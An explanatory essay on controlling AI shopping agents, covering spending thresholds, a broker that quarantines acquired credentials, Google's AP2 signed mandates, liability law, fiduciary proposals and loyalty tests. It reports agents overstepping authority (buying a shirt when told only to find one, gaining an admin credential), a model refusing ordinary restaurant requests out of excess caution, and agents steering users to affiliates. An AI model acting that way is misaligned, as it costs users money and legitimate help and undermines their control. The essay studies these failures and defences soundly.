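A good policy gives the agent more freedom where its mistakes are easy to repair. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for matching an agent's authority to the task. It recommends stricter controls on tasks with irreversible effects, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider, than on reversible ones such as drafting an email. Other factors include how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, how much private context the task needs, and how subjective success is.

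The figures for the broad agent give a rough threshold for when it should ask before making a purchase. Approving an action takes the parent 30 seconds, worth 25 cents, and the agent makes a harmful mistake in 0.5 per cent of its actions. If she caught every mistake, asking her would be worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $50 that she couldn't recover. If she caught only 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the threshold would be about $370. On either assumption, the agent should ask before it buys $1,900 of nonrefundable seats, but not before it makes a booking with a $40 cancellation fee.

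The software would have to check the terms at the time of each action, since a cottage may be free to cancel until 1 July and nonrefundable after that. The passport scans need a separate rule because sending them involves no payment. Whether the parent will like the cottage is largely a matter of taste, so a mistake is harder for software to detect, even when it is easy to reverse.

### What the agent acquires along the way

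Spending limits don't cover the powers that an agent can gain from a purchase, as Zhu and Wang showed with the $20 computer that came with an administrator's credential. They propose a separate decision after delivery. A program called a broker first puts whatever the seller returns in quarantine, where the agent can't use it. Another program then reads the seller's records to find out what the new resource can do. If its powers fit the user's limits, the broker activates the resource. The agent receives only a reference to it and must use it through the broker each time.

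In the case of the $20 computer, the payment would go through, but the agent would never receive the administrator's credential. A refund would not let the agent get a replacement while the first credential still worked. Cloud companies already make a similar distinction. Amazon's cloud service, for example, has separate permissions for starting a computer and for attaching a particular set of powers to it.

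The holiday agent might meet a smaller version of the problem if it joined a car-hire club for a discount and the club kept the parent's card on file for future rentals. Zhu and Wang's broker could hold back the new account until someone had checked its terms. Their reference model accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events they constructed and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. However, their proofs assume that every purchase and every later use goes through the broker, and that the seller's records are authentic. If the club emailed a login to a mailbox the agent could read, the agent could use the account before anyone had checked its terms.

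### Where the standards stand

Companies that have never dealt with each other can use these mechanisms only if they can read one another's credentials. Current standards cover the basics. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol connects agents to each other. Zhou and Zhang write that these protocols standardise authentication and broad scopes. MCP also recommends that agents start with a minimal scope and ask for more as needed.

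MCP relies on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth 2.0 drafted at the IETF, a major internet standards body. According to Ibrahim and Li, the revision better protects the exchange of tokens but handles delegation and scope the same way. When one agent delegates to another, a developer may have to nest several tokens, each with contents fixed when it is issued. Researchers have proposed delegation tokens that would extend OAuth to agents.

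The IETF also has a draft on authenticating agents, but GLEIF expects practical solutions to take time to become robust standards. GLEIF's own Agent Mandate Credential is still a proposal. As of September 2026, it had no formal data format and no standard way for payment companies to check the chain, and its designers had not decided whether one agent should be able to delegate to another. GLEIF thinks standards bodies should focus on connecting agents to existing organisational identities instead of inventing new identities for AI.

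GLEIF considers five candidates to run the software that approves or refuses each payment: the customer's bank, the payment network, an identity network, a specialised start-up and the customer's own company. A bank fits existing liability rules but may be slow to build the system. Running it in-house gives a company the most control, but most small firms could not do this. Each candidate also has commercial reasons to want the job. A parent is unlikely to run her own software, so her agent's provider may well do it, even if that provider earns a fee on the agent's purchases.

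GLEIF's chain begins with a registered organisation, so it could identify the company behind the parent's agent, but not the parent or what she asked for. Payment companies are trying to fill that gap with mandates, which give the seller or the bank a signed record of what the user authorised.

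## Signed records of what a user authorised

When the holiday agent tries to buy four seats at three in the morning, the airline can't ask the parent whether she wants them. A mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what she allowed, gives the airline evidence it can check without her. The signer uses a private key that nobody else should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed the mandate and that the text hasn't changed since.

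A signature that identifies only the agent would not be enough. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, or after the authority of the person behind it has changed. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system for checking authority, but the problem existed before agents. In one of their examples, a company pays a supplier whose bank details changed after someone approved the invoice.

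Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. The first version mainly covered purchases that the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026). Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its standards for passwordless sign-in.

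### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

| Role | In the holiday example |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The agent that finds the seats and assembles the order |
| Merchant | The airline |
| Credential provider | The digital wallet that holds the parent's card and releases a payment token |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that collects the money for the airline |
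| Trusted surface | The screen where the parent reads and approves a mandate |

The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The merchant and the payment companies may use language models to communicate, but their checks must also run in ordinary code, because the protocol's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker. One company can fill several roles. For example, it could supply the agent, the approval screen and the wallet.

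AP2 has two types of mandate because merchants and payment companies need to know different things. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor what the agent may pay. Each type has a closed and an open form. A closed mandate authorises one particular order or payment, while an open mandate sets conditions that a later order or payment must meet and names the agent that may use the mandate.

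Both closed mandates refer to the same order, so nobody can use money approved for one purchase to pay for another. When the agent has chosen the seats, the airline writes out the order and signs it. Software then computes

H = hash(signed order),

where a hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the data. If the price changes by a cent, so does H. The checkout mandate and the payment mandate both contain H. The airline computes H again from the order it signed and rejects a checkout mandate with a different value. The payment processor makes a similar comparison. If a thief attached the parent's payment mandate to an order for a laptop, the values would not match.

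The hash also lets the wallet and the bank confirm that a payment belongs to an order without seeing what is in the order. They can't work backwards from H, but a bank with the airline's price list could compute the hash of every plausible order and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires the airline to use a signature method that adds random data, so two otherwise identical orders have different hashes.

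### Buying with the parent present

Suppose the parent is looking at her phone when the agent finds the seats for $1,900. The airline signs the order, and the agent asks the wallet which cards it can use. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, where the parent reads the details and confirms with her face or fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.

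The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for that purchase. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the airline, which compares the mandate with its own order and asks the processor to take the payment. The processor checks that the payment mandate matches the order, then signs a payment receipt, and the airline signs a checkout receipt. Each receipt records success or an error and contains the hash of the corresponding mandate.

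The parent's mandates may be signed with her own key or with the agent provider's, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. In the first arrangement, an outside issuer that the seller trusts has given her a digital credential, and her wallet or phone signs with the credential's key. In the second, the provider signs after recording her consent through its own screen. The second is simpler because she needs no credential beforehand, though each seller has to decide which providers to trust. It is also weaker evidence if she and the provider disagree about what she approved, because the proof of her consent is the provider's own statement.

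According to the documentation, an ordinary checkout can often replace these signed records when the user is present. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, already gets the user's approval before each payment, so AP2 adds more when the user is away.

### Buying while she is asleep

In this case, the parent signs before the agent shops. The agent describes the task as it understands it, and she confirms on the trusted surface. The surface then signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's private key.

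The cheap seats appear at three in the morning, and the airline signs the order as before. The agent picks the open mandates that fit, drafts the closed ones and signs them itself. Each closed mandate contains the hash of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can later pair it with a more permissive one. The wallet receives the open and closed payment mandates, and the airline receives the open and closed checkout mandates. Both check that the agent named in the open mandate signed the closed one, and that the purchase meets the open mandate's conditions.

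| Who signs | Parent present | Parent absent |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | The order and the checkout receipt | The order and the checkout receipt |
| Parent, or the provider after she consents | Both closed mandates, once she has seen the order | Both open mandates, before the agent shops |
| Agent | Nothing | Both closed mandates |
| Payment processor | The payment receipt | The payment receipt |

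If the airline's software doesn't recognise one of the conditions, it must treat the condition as unmet. It can then return an error requesting the parent's direct approval of the finished order. That is the safe choice, but the seats may be gone by the time she wakes up and sees the request.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and that the agent's provider let users manage the mandates still in force. The checks it prescribes for the airline and the wallet do not include one for whether the parent has since changed her mind. Blackburn and colleagues propose checking at the time of payment that the authority is still valid. A recent record would be enough for low-risk payments, but high-risk ones would need a live check.

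### What an open mandate can hold

Version 0.2 defines two conditions for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates. Most of them could be useful to the parent:

| What the parent wants | Condition | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Four seats on one of three flights | Line items, which list acceptable products and a quantity | Any other flight she would have liked |
| Only sellers she has chosen | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Sellers the agent discovers later |
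| Use of the family card | Allowed payment instruments | |
| At most $2,200 for the flights | Amount range | Whether the price is fair |
| Payment by 30 June | Execution date | The dates of travel |
| Money for this order only | Reference to the open checkout mandate | |
| Eight weekly grocery orders for at most $800 in total | Recurrence and budget | |

The eighth payment condition restricts which companies may initiate a payment, such as a bank transfer.

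The line-item condition is strict. Suppose the parent's mandate calls for four seats and two checked bags, each as a separate item. The documentation suggests matching the order against her list so that each item fills one place, and accepting the order only if

items matched = items required = items ordered.

The right order passes because the numbers of items required, matched and ordered are all 6. An order without the bags fails because only 4 of the 6 required items are matched, and an order with travel insurance added fails because 7 items are ordered but only 6 are matched. Checking the order against a mandate like this would have revealed the missing bags in Wagman's example.

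The suggested test would also accept two seats on each of two listed flights, which would split up the family. But another part of the documentation permits only one choice from each list of alternatives. The money fields are also inconsistent. The definition of the amount range requires whole cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently meaning dollars. A wallet that followed the definition and one that followed the example would apply limits that differ by a factor of 100.

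The parent's overall ceiling of $5,000 is harder to encode. An open payment mandate must refer to its open checkout mandate, and the rules for line items don't let the agent split a checkout mandate across several orders. If she books through three companies, she needs three pairs of mandates and has to divide the money beforehand, perhaps into $2,200 for flights, $2,300 for the cottage and $500 for the car. Suppose the flights cost $1,900 and the best cottage $2,500. With a $500 car the holiday would cost $4,900, but the agent can't book that cottage without a new mandate because it exceeds the $2,300 limit.

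"Any refundable fare" isn't among the defined conditions either. The agent could list refundable fares for her to approve, or the travel industry could define a new condition, which would work only with airlines and wallets whose software supported it. Version 0.2 also has no procedure for passing a mandate to another agent, such as one that specialises in flights.

### Rival schemes and how many people use them

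Other payment schemes verify different things. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops recognise the agent. The agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a list of approved agents. The protocol is similar to Web Bot Auth, which OpenAI asks sites to recognise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that such schemes let a shop admit trusted agents while still blocking other bots, but recognising an agent doesn't establish what its user wanted.

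Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent puts the shopper's verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction into one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance, and requires a biometric check before the agent can complete a purchase. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* presents this as a way to give shoppers, retailers and card issuers the same facts when something goes wrong. American Express has its own framework for recording a cardholder's intent.

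OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the seller a payment token limited to that seller and a maximum amount. The x402 protocol, named after the web's "payment required" code, lets agents pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. A site responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a transfer and repeats the request. AP2's documentation includes a sample that uses AP2 mandates for the user's authorisation and x402 for the payment.

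| Scheme | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The order and payment met conditions that someone signed for the user | Whether the conditions matched her request |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent sent the request | What the user authorised it to buy |
| Verifiable Intent | A verified person gave certain instructions, and a certain purchase followed | Whether the agent understood them as she did |
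| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The token is valid for this seller and amount | What she asked for before checkout |
| x402 | Someone with the wallet's key authorised the transfer | Who that was, and for what task |

Few purchases have tested any of this. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own. Google's documentation describes fully delegated purchases as coming "in the near future", and its sample agents use mock payment companies. Walmart, Target and other large retailers back the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google standard for catalogues and checkouts, but they may not accept mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes AP2 as an extension that takes effect only if both the shop and the shopping platform support it.

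OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025 and had scaled it back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few shoppers completed a purchase. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports this and puts agents' share of online shopping worldwide at about 0.4 per cent of transactions and 0.2 per cent of their value, so the average purchase through an agent is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. In a survey it cites of 26,000 people, 9 per cent were open to letting an agent buy independently within limits they had set. These figures were published in May 2026, before Muse, dots or ChatGPT Wallet existed, so current use is probably higher.

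Payment law can also hold back adoption. Fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in Britain, largely because payment rules require active consent at the point of sale, according to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*. A mandate the parent signed the night before might not count as active consent.

### From the order back to the request

If the parent disputes a charge, the card network can compare the mandates with the receipts and recompute the hashes. This would expose an airline that charged more than the signed order, or a user who denied an order she had approved. The design leaves others to decide who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records and how investigators obtain them.

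AP2's records also begin only after the agent has interpreted the request. The agent drafts the conditions, and the mandates have no defined field for the parent's own words. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user intended.

An agent bought a shirt after its user had told it only to find one. In a Fortune article, Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, attributes the dispute to each company being able to verify only its own part. The retailer may recognise the agent's provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may identify the same customer by a different label. Even if investigators match these labels and find the transaction, they still need evidence of the original request to establish whether the user authorised it.

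AP2 would probably have stopped the purchase if the retailer had required a mandate, because the user never signed one for that task. A retailer that also accepted ordinary logged-in orders could still have allowed it. The agent could also have presented an unused mandate from a week earlier, if the user had signed one then for the same shirt. That mandate would contain the price limit and the list of acceptable shirts, but nothing to show that it was for the earlier task.

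In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Luitel proposes five conditions for closing the gap:

1. A verifiable record ties together the user's account, the agent at a specific time and the task.
2. The limits apply to that task alone.
3. A verifiable link connects the records of every company involved.
4. Someone checks the limits before each action.
5. Anyone inspecting the records can detect later changes.

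For the shirt, the provider would turn the request into limits such as searching for no more than 15 minutes, buying nothing and not authorising another agent to buy anything. The user would approve these limits before the agent started, and the provider would keep her original wording so that investigators could compare the two. At checkout, the retailer would read the signed limits and refuse the order, even though the agent's access token allowed purchases. The user would then receive a plain-language receipt saying that her agent had tried to buy the shirt and why the purchase had failed.

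AP2 already meets some of these requirements. Its signatures expose later changes, the merchant and the wallet check the conditions before a purchase, and a shared hash links the order to the payment. It does less to link the order or the payment to the task, or to control what an agent does besides buying.

The seller's terms need a record too. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them. PYMNTS notes that a traveller who sets a $3,000 limit has not agreed to everything the agent picks within it. In AP2, the merchant can include its return policy in the signed order, so the airline could include its cancellation terms there. That would prove what the terms were, but the parent might not have seen them if she was asleep.

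### The privacy cost of linking the records

Luitel suggests connecting the records by giving each task a random reference number, which would be included in every request. It would contain no name or account number and grant no authority by itself. The retailer, the payment service and the provider would all store it. Engineers already use trace identifiers in a similar way to follow one operation through several computer systems.

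Even a random reference number can be used to link a user's records if several companies store it. For the family holiday, the airline, the cottage site and the car-hire company would all hold the same reference. Anyone who obtained their records could work out where the family was going, how they would travel and when their home would be empty. Luitel therefore wants the reference to be short-lived and visible only to companies that take part in the task. But a dispute may arise months after the booking, so those companies would have to keep the reference long after the agent stopped using it.

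AP2 reveals less because each order has its own hash. The airline and the car-hire company can't use those hashes to discover that they served the same holiday, but this also prevents an investigator from using them to group the orders into one task. AP2 also lets the agent reveal only the parts of an open mandate that the recipient needs. If the parent approved five cottages, the booking site would see the one she got, with hashes in place of the other four. The trusted surface can add decoy hashes so that the site can't count the alternatives.

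The company that checks a payment against the parent's ceiling still has to see the ceiling. An airline that processed its own payments might therefore learn that she would have paid $2,200 for seats that cost her $1,900, and it could use that information to set the price the next time she booked.

Agreement on common records for consumer agents may take a while. The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft concept paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. Its proposed first effort covers agents working inside organisations, where their actions are easier to see and control, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving delegation and keeping auditable records. It would also generally require certain agents to record their actions in real time.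 Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's first instruction, through each company's system, to the final outcome.

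## The case for legal duties on agent providers

Agent providers are best placed to build good limits, but these cost money to build, and a provider may lose nothing if it doesn't build them. When the holiday agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, the parent loses $1,900, while the airline keeps the fare and the provider still collects her subscription. People who favour legal duties argue that providers will build limits well only when they have to pay for the harm that better limits would have prevented.

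Competition could have the same effect if users could tell a careful provider from a careless one. But the most expensive mistakes are rare, so a user may see months of good results from either, and she can't inspect the provider's safety tests.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the economic version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost, whether or not that party is morally to blame.

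The invented figures for the broad agent illustrate this. The agent loses $300 a month, and approving every action takes $100 worth of the parent's time but prevents only about $41 of the losses. Suppose the provider could prevent 60 per cent of the losses with better software that costs $20 a month per user.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 | $300 |
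| The parent approves every action | $100 | $259 | $359 |
| The provider improves its software | $20 | $120 | $140 |

Only the provider's precaution is worth taking. It costs the provider $20 and reduces losses by $180, but the provider saves that $180 only if it, rather than the parent, bears the losses. The parent could also offer to pay $20 more for a safer agent, but she would need a way to know that the software worked.

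The cheapest cost avoider depends on the mistake. An airline can label a fare as nonrefundable more easily than a provider can work it out from the small print, and only the parent knows that her son gets carsick. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) suggests a similar test for dividing liability among the companies and people involved, based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Kolt prefers this to a test based on blame, because everyone who built or ran the agent could point to its autonomy and deny responsibility.

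### What happened with chip cards

The card industry has already tried to change behaviour by changing who bears losses. Before October 2015, when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop, the bank that issued the real card usually bore the loss. Counterfeiters could copy the magnetic stripe, but a chip produces a new code for each payment, so copied data is of little use. Shops had to buy new terminals to read chips, though most of the savings would have gone to the banks.

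On 1 October 2015 the major card networks changed their rules so that the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip. The shop paid if it swiped the stripe of a chip card because it had no chip terminal, and the bank paid if it had issued a card without a chip and the shop had a terminal. The networks did this by changing private contracts, and no law required it.

Visa reported that the number of US merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from about 400,000 to about 3 million in roughly three years. Counterfeit fraud fell by more than three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. The new rule probably wasn't the only cause, since large data breaches had already given banks a reason to replace cards. The networks delayed the change for petrol stations until 2021, and those stations were slower to upgrade their pumps, which suggests that the financial incentive mattered. Thieves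 also moved to online shopping, where the chip gave no protection.

A similar rule for agents could place the loss on a seller that ignored the spending limit in a signed mandate, or on a provider whose agent never passed the limit on. But the card networks had a working chip standard before they moved the losses, whereas few sellers can read a mandate yet. The card rule also depended on whether the terminal had read a chip, which anyone could check afterwards. There is no comparable way to check whether an agent misunderstood a request for "somewhere nice by the sea".

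### What agency law offers

Courts have centuries of experience with people who act for others. In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, sets out the main rules.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has said and done. Kolt notes that the agent must interpret her instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what she meant. This standard is more demanding than the scope of an access token. A human travel agent who held the parent's card would know that "by the sea" rules out a cottage 40 minutes inland, even though the card could be used to pay for it.

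The rule of apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. If a parent has led a cottage owner to believe that someone speaks for her, she generally has to honour what that person agrees to, even if she had privately told him not to agree to it. An owner who received an acceptance from the parent's own email address could argue that the same rule applies to the parent's AI agent.

The principal must also pay for harm that the agent wrongfully causes while acting within its actual authority, and for her own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Kolt thinks a similar rule could apply to companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

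In return, the agent owes the principal legal duties of care and loyalty. Care means the competence that similar agents normally show, and agents with special skills must meet a higher standard. Loyalty means acting in the principal's interest, without undisclosed conflicts. The duty of loyalty bars an agent from taking secret commissions, helping the other side of a deal or using the principal's confidential information for someone else. People who owe this duty are called fiduciaries. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a doctor, who knows far more than the patient and could profit from that advantage if the law allowed it.

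### Where the analogy fails

An AI agent can't owe these duties itself. It is not a legal person, owns nothing a court could award to a victim, and has no career to lose. Kolt adds that commissions and penalties work on people because they care about money. A developer could train an agent to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty is supposed to prevent. Many of an agent's failures also come from incompetence, which better incentives don't fix.

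Some scholars have proposed making AI systems legal persons, as companies are. Shruti Rajagopalan argues against this in a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. Some AI agents, however, have no identifiable person behind them. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can achieve the practical aims of personhood by attributing an AI agent's conduct to someone else under agency principles.

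A human agent normally serves one principal in a given deal, but several parties influence an AI agent: the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product and the user. It is therefore unclear to whom the AI agent would owe loyalty. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that it can't give anyone undivided loyalty, because the provider's instructions override the user's for safety reasons. Without that restriction, an agent might carry out illegal orders. The paper concludes that the company providing the service is the only plausible agent in the legal sense.

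Even that depends on whose service it is. In the paper's example, a traveller asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight under $300. The agent probably owes the traveller no loyalty, because the traveller is an outside party, like a customer talking to a shop assistant. An airline's agent may feel the same to use as a personal agent, so travellers could easily trust it as they would their own.

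Agency law could also reward carelessness. A person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control they have over the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that people who run AI programs could therefore avoid liability by failing to control them.

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and current AI agents don't have intentions as people do. If an agent falsely tells a cottage owner that the family has no dog, a fraud claim may fail because nobody meant to deceive the owner. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose using objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. They do not regard the programs as the responsible actors, so the question would be whether the people and companies behind an agent took enough care in its design, training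 and use.

### What providers promise now

Providers could accept a duty of loyalty by contract, without a new law. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in April 2026 and found that none did so. None of the four companies expressly denies being the user's agent, but their terms shift risk to the user by warning about accuracy and offering the service "as is". Anthropic's terms make the user responsible for all actions the service takes. Paying for a better plan adds features but doesn't strengthen the provider's duties.

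Three of the companies' quoted terms also cap what they will pay:

| Provider | Cap | Cap for a user who has paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater | $120 |
| Google | $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $240 |
| xAI | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater | $240 |

None of these would cover $1,900 of flights, though local consumer law may override a cap. The review predates dots and Muse, whose terms may differ.

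Greenwood argues that these terms are a commercial choice. Companies that sell software to American law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because a client could lose the right to keep documents out of court if the firm shared them with an ordinary outsider. Law firms won't buy without that promise. A parent booking a holiday has much less bargaining power and probably won't compare liability clauses first.

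### Fiduciary status for developers and deployers

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) want Congress to impose the duty. Their brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Designing Loyalty*, covers both the developers who train the underlying models and the deployers who offer agents to users. They doubt that courts would impose the duty under existing agency law, because users don't directly control what these companies do.

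They propose four obligations:

- Disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- Use the data an agent collects only for the user's task, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- Get her consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

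They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. Their example is a travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

The duty would apply only while an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated. It would start in regulated sectors such as health and finance, so it might not cover the holiday agent at first. The brief appeared in August 2026 and remains a proposal.

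### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has gone further. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. The June text, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require a user's agent to:

- protect her data, and never use it for advertising or profiling;
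- avoid benefiting itself at her expense, causing her foreseeable harm or acting against her directions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- record its actions in real time and show her the records on request;
- pass her authority to another company's agent only with her express permission.

Providers could not remove these duties through their terms of service. The rule about reasonable expectations is broader than any limit that software can enforce, since booking flights on the wrong weekend could break it even if the flights cost less than the parent's spending limit.

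The bill would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules from the register. Independent bodies could certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent complied unless someone showed otherwise. The draft also counts a user who runs her own agent as a provider, so a hobbyist with an open-source agent would have to register before using it on a covered platform.

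In exchange for these duties, agents would gain a right of access to large online services. Any retail, finance, social media or AI service with more than 50 million US customers would have to maintain an interface for registered agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. The service could charge proportionate fees and refuse an agent on security grounds, but it would have to give reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days). That would probably end the blanket bans at the largest banks and shops. Giving agents their own means of access would also settle a question left open by the ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that, like Perplexity's, work through the user's browser.

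The provisions on money are weaker. Users could complain to the FTC, but the bill gives them no right to sue. The FTC would count each affected user separately when setting fines, and under existing law it can ask a court to order refunds. But the bill attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when they form "a pattern or practice", so a single violation might not be enough. The bill also doesn't divide losses between users, sellers and providers. It would set up a government working group on harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, but the group would cover harm to businesses and the government, not to users.

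The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office suggests that providers might still be allowed to earn commissions from affiliate links if the agent doesn't put its own interests ahead of the user's. Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse might therefore be legal if it didn't lead Muse to choose a worse shop.

### Product liability and insurance

European law, by contrast, treats software as a product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly includes AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, and the directive covers products that go on sale after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Companies can't exclude this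 liability in their contracts.

However, the directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, and leaves out purely financial loss. If a defective agent deleted the family's photographs, the parent might have a claim. If it wasted $1,900 on flights or sent the passport scans to a stranger, she would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

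If providers faced any of these liabilities, insurance could give them an incentive to take care before anyone suffers a loss. An insurer that expected to pay for agents' mistakes would charge careful providers less, and might insist on spending limits or outside tests. Businesses can already buy some cover from Armilla, a Canadian company that in 2025 began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI that underperforms. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

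Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because agents that share a model might all fail in the same month. An insurer would have to hold enough money in reserve to cover that month's claims or cap what it would pay.

### Whether anyone can measure loyalty

A duty is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a company has broken it. Greenwood tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, would follow duties written into its instructions when given 47 invented requests. Greenwood used a second model to grade the responses, which passed in all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones.

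All seven failures were cases of excessive caution. When asked to recommend a restaurant, the model replied that it was authorised to deal only with approved vendors such as Apple and Amazon. This is a warning that a provider afraid of liability might make its agent refuse ordinary requests.

The test reveals much less about conflicts of interest, because only three scenarios checked for them. The model passed all three, but an agent that behaved disloyally half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method, not as proof that any product is loyal. A company may also influence an agent through the agent's training or the order of its search results, without the agent's instructions mentioning it.

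Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet audit agents as the bill requires. Records of what an agent did may be accurate, but its explanation of why is unreliable. A wrong guess about what the user wanted can also look like favouritism. For example, an agent that books a parent into an affiliated hotel may have wrongly guessed that the parent would like the pool.

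Goodman replies that lawmakers can advance the technology by requiring audits and funding the research behind them. Auditors also don't need to explain every choice an agent makes. They could give it the same request thousands of times, changing which hotel pays a commission each time, and check whether it books a hotel more often when that hotel pays. This would show whether the agent generally favours hotels that pay commission, but not whether it did so when it booked the parent's hotel.

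### Whether new duties would do more harm than good

Genasci Smith and colleagues dispute the view that existing law is enough. Companies already have to avoid deceiving customers, and FTC guidelines call for disclosing paid endorsements, but they point out that the FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated advertising, not conflicts of interest inside a product. They don't think private lawsuits would fill the gap, even if Congress allowed them, because a user rarely knows that her agent steered her and her own loss is usually small. The FTC may not be a dependable enforcer either. Goodman notes that a 2026 Supreme Court decision upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners, which makes the agency less independent.

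A more serious worry is that heavy liability would keep useful products off the market. Kolt warns that if the law held specialised agents to a higher standard, as it does human specialists, large companies might avoid building them, and weaker companies might then build less reliable ones.

Liability may make a good product more expensive without destroying it, as the invented figures illustrate. Suppose the provider charges $20 a month and the parent bears the $300 of losses. Her agent saves her $800 worth of effort, so she comes out $480 ahead. If the provider had to cover every loss, it would spend another $20 on better software and $120 on the remaining claims. It could then charge $160 and leave her $640 ahead. But someone who uses the agent once a month would not pay $160, so the provider would need cheaper plans with narrower powers. Lawmakers could instead require only reasonable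 care, which would cost providers less but leave users with some of the losses.

Users might take less care if they knew that someone else would pay for their losses. A parent might approve flights without checking the dates, for example. The law could make users bear the first part of each loss, or reduce their claims if their instructions were careless, much as refund rules for payments can depend on what the customer did. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so users' checks may not prevent much harm anyway.

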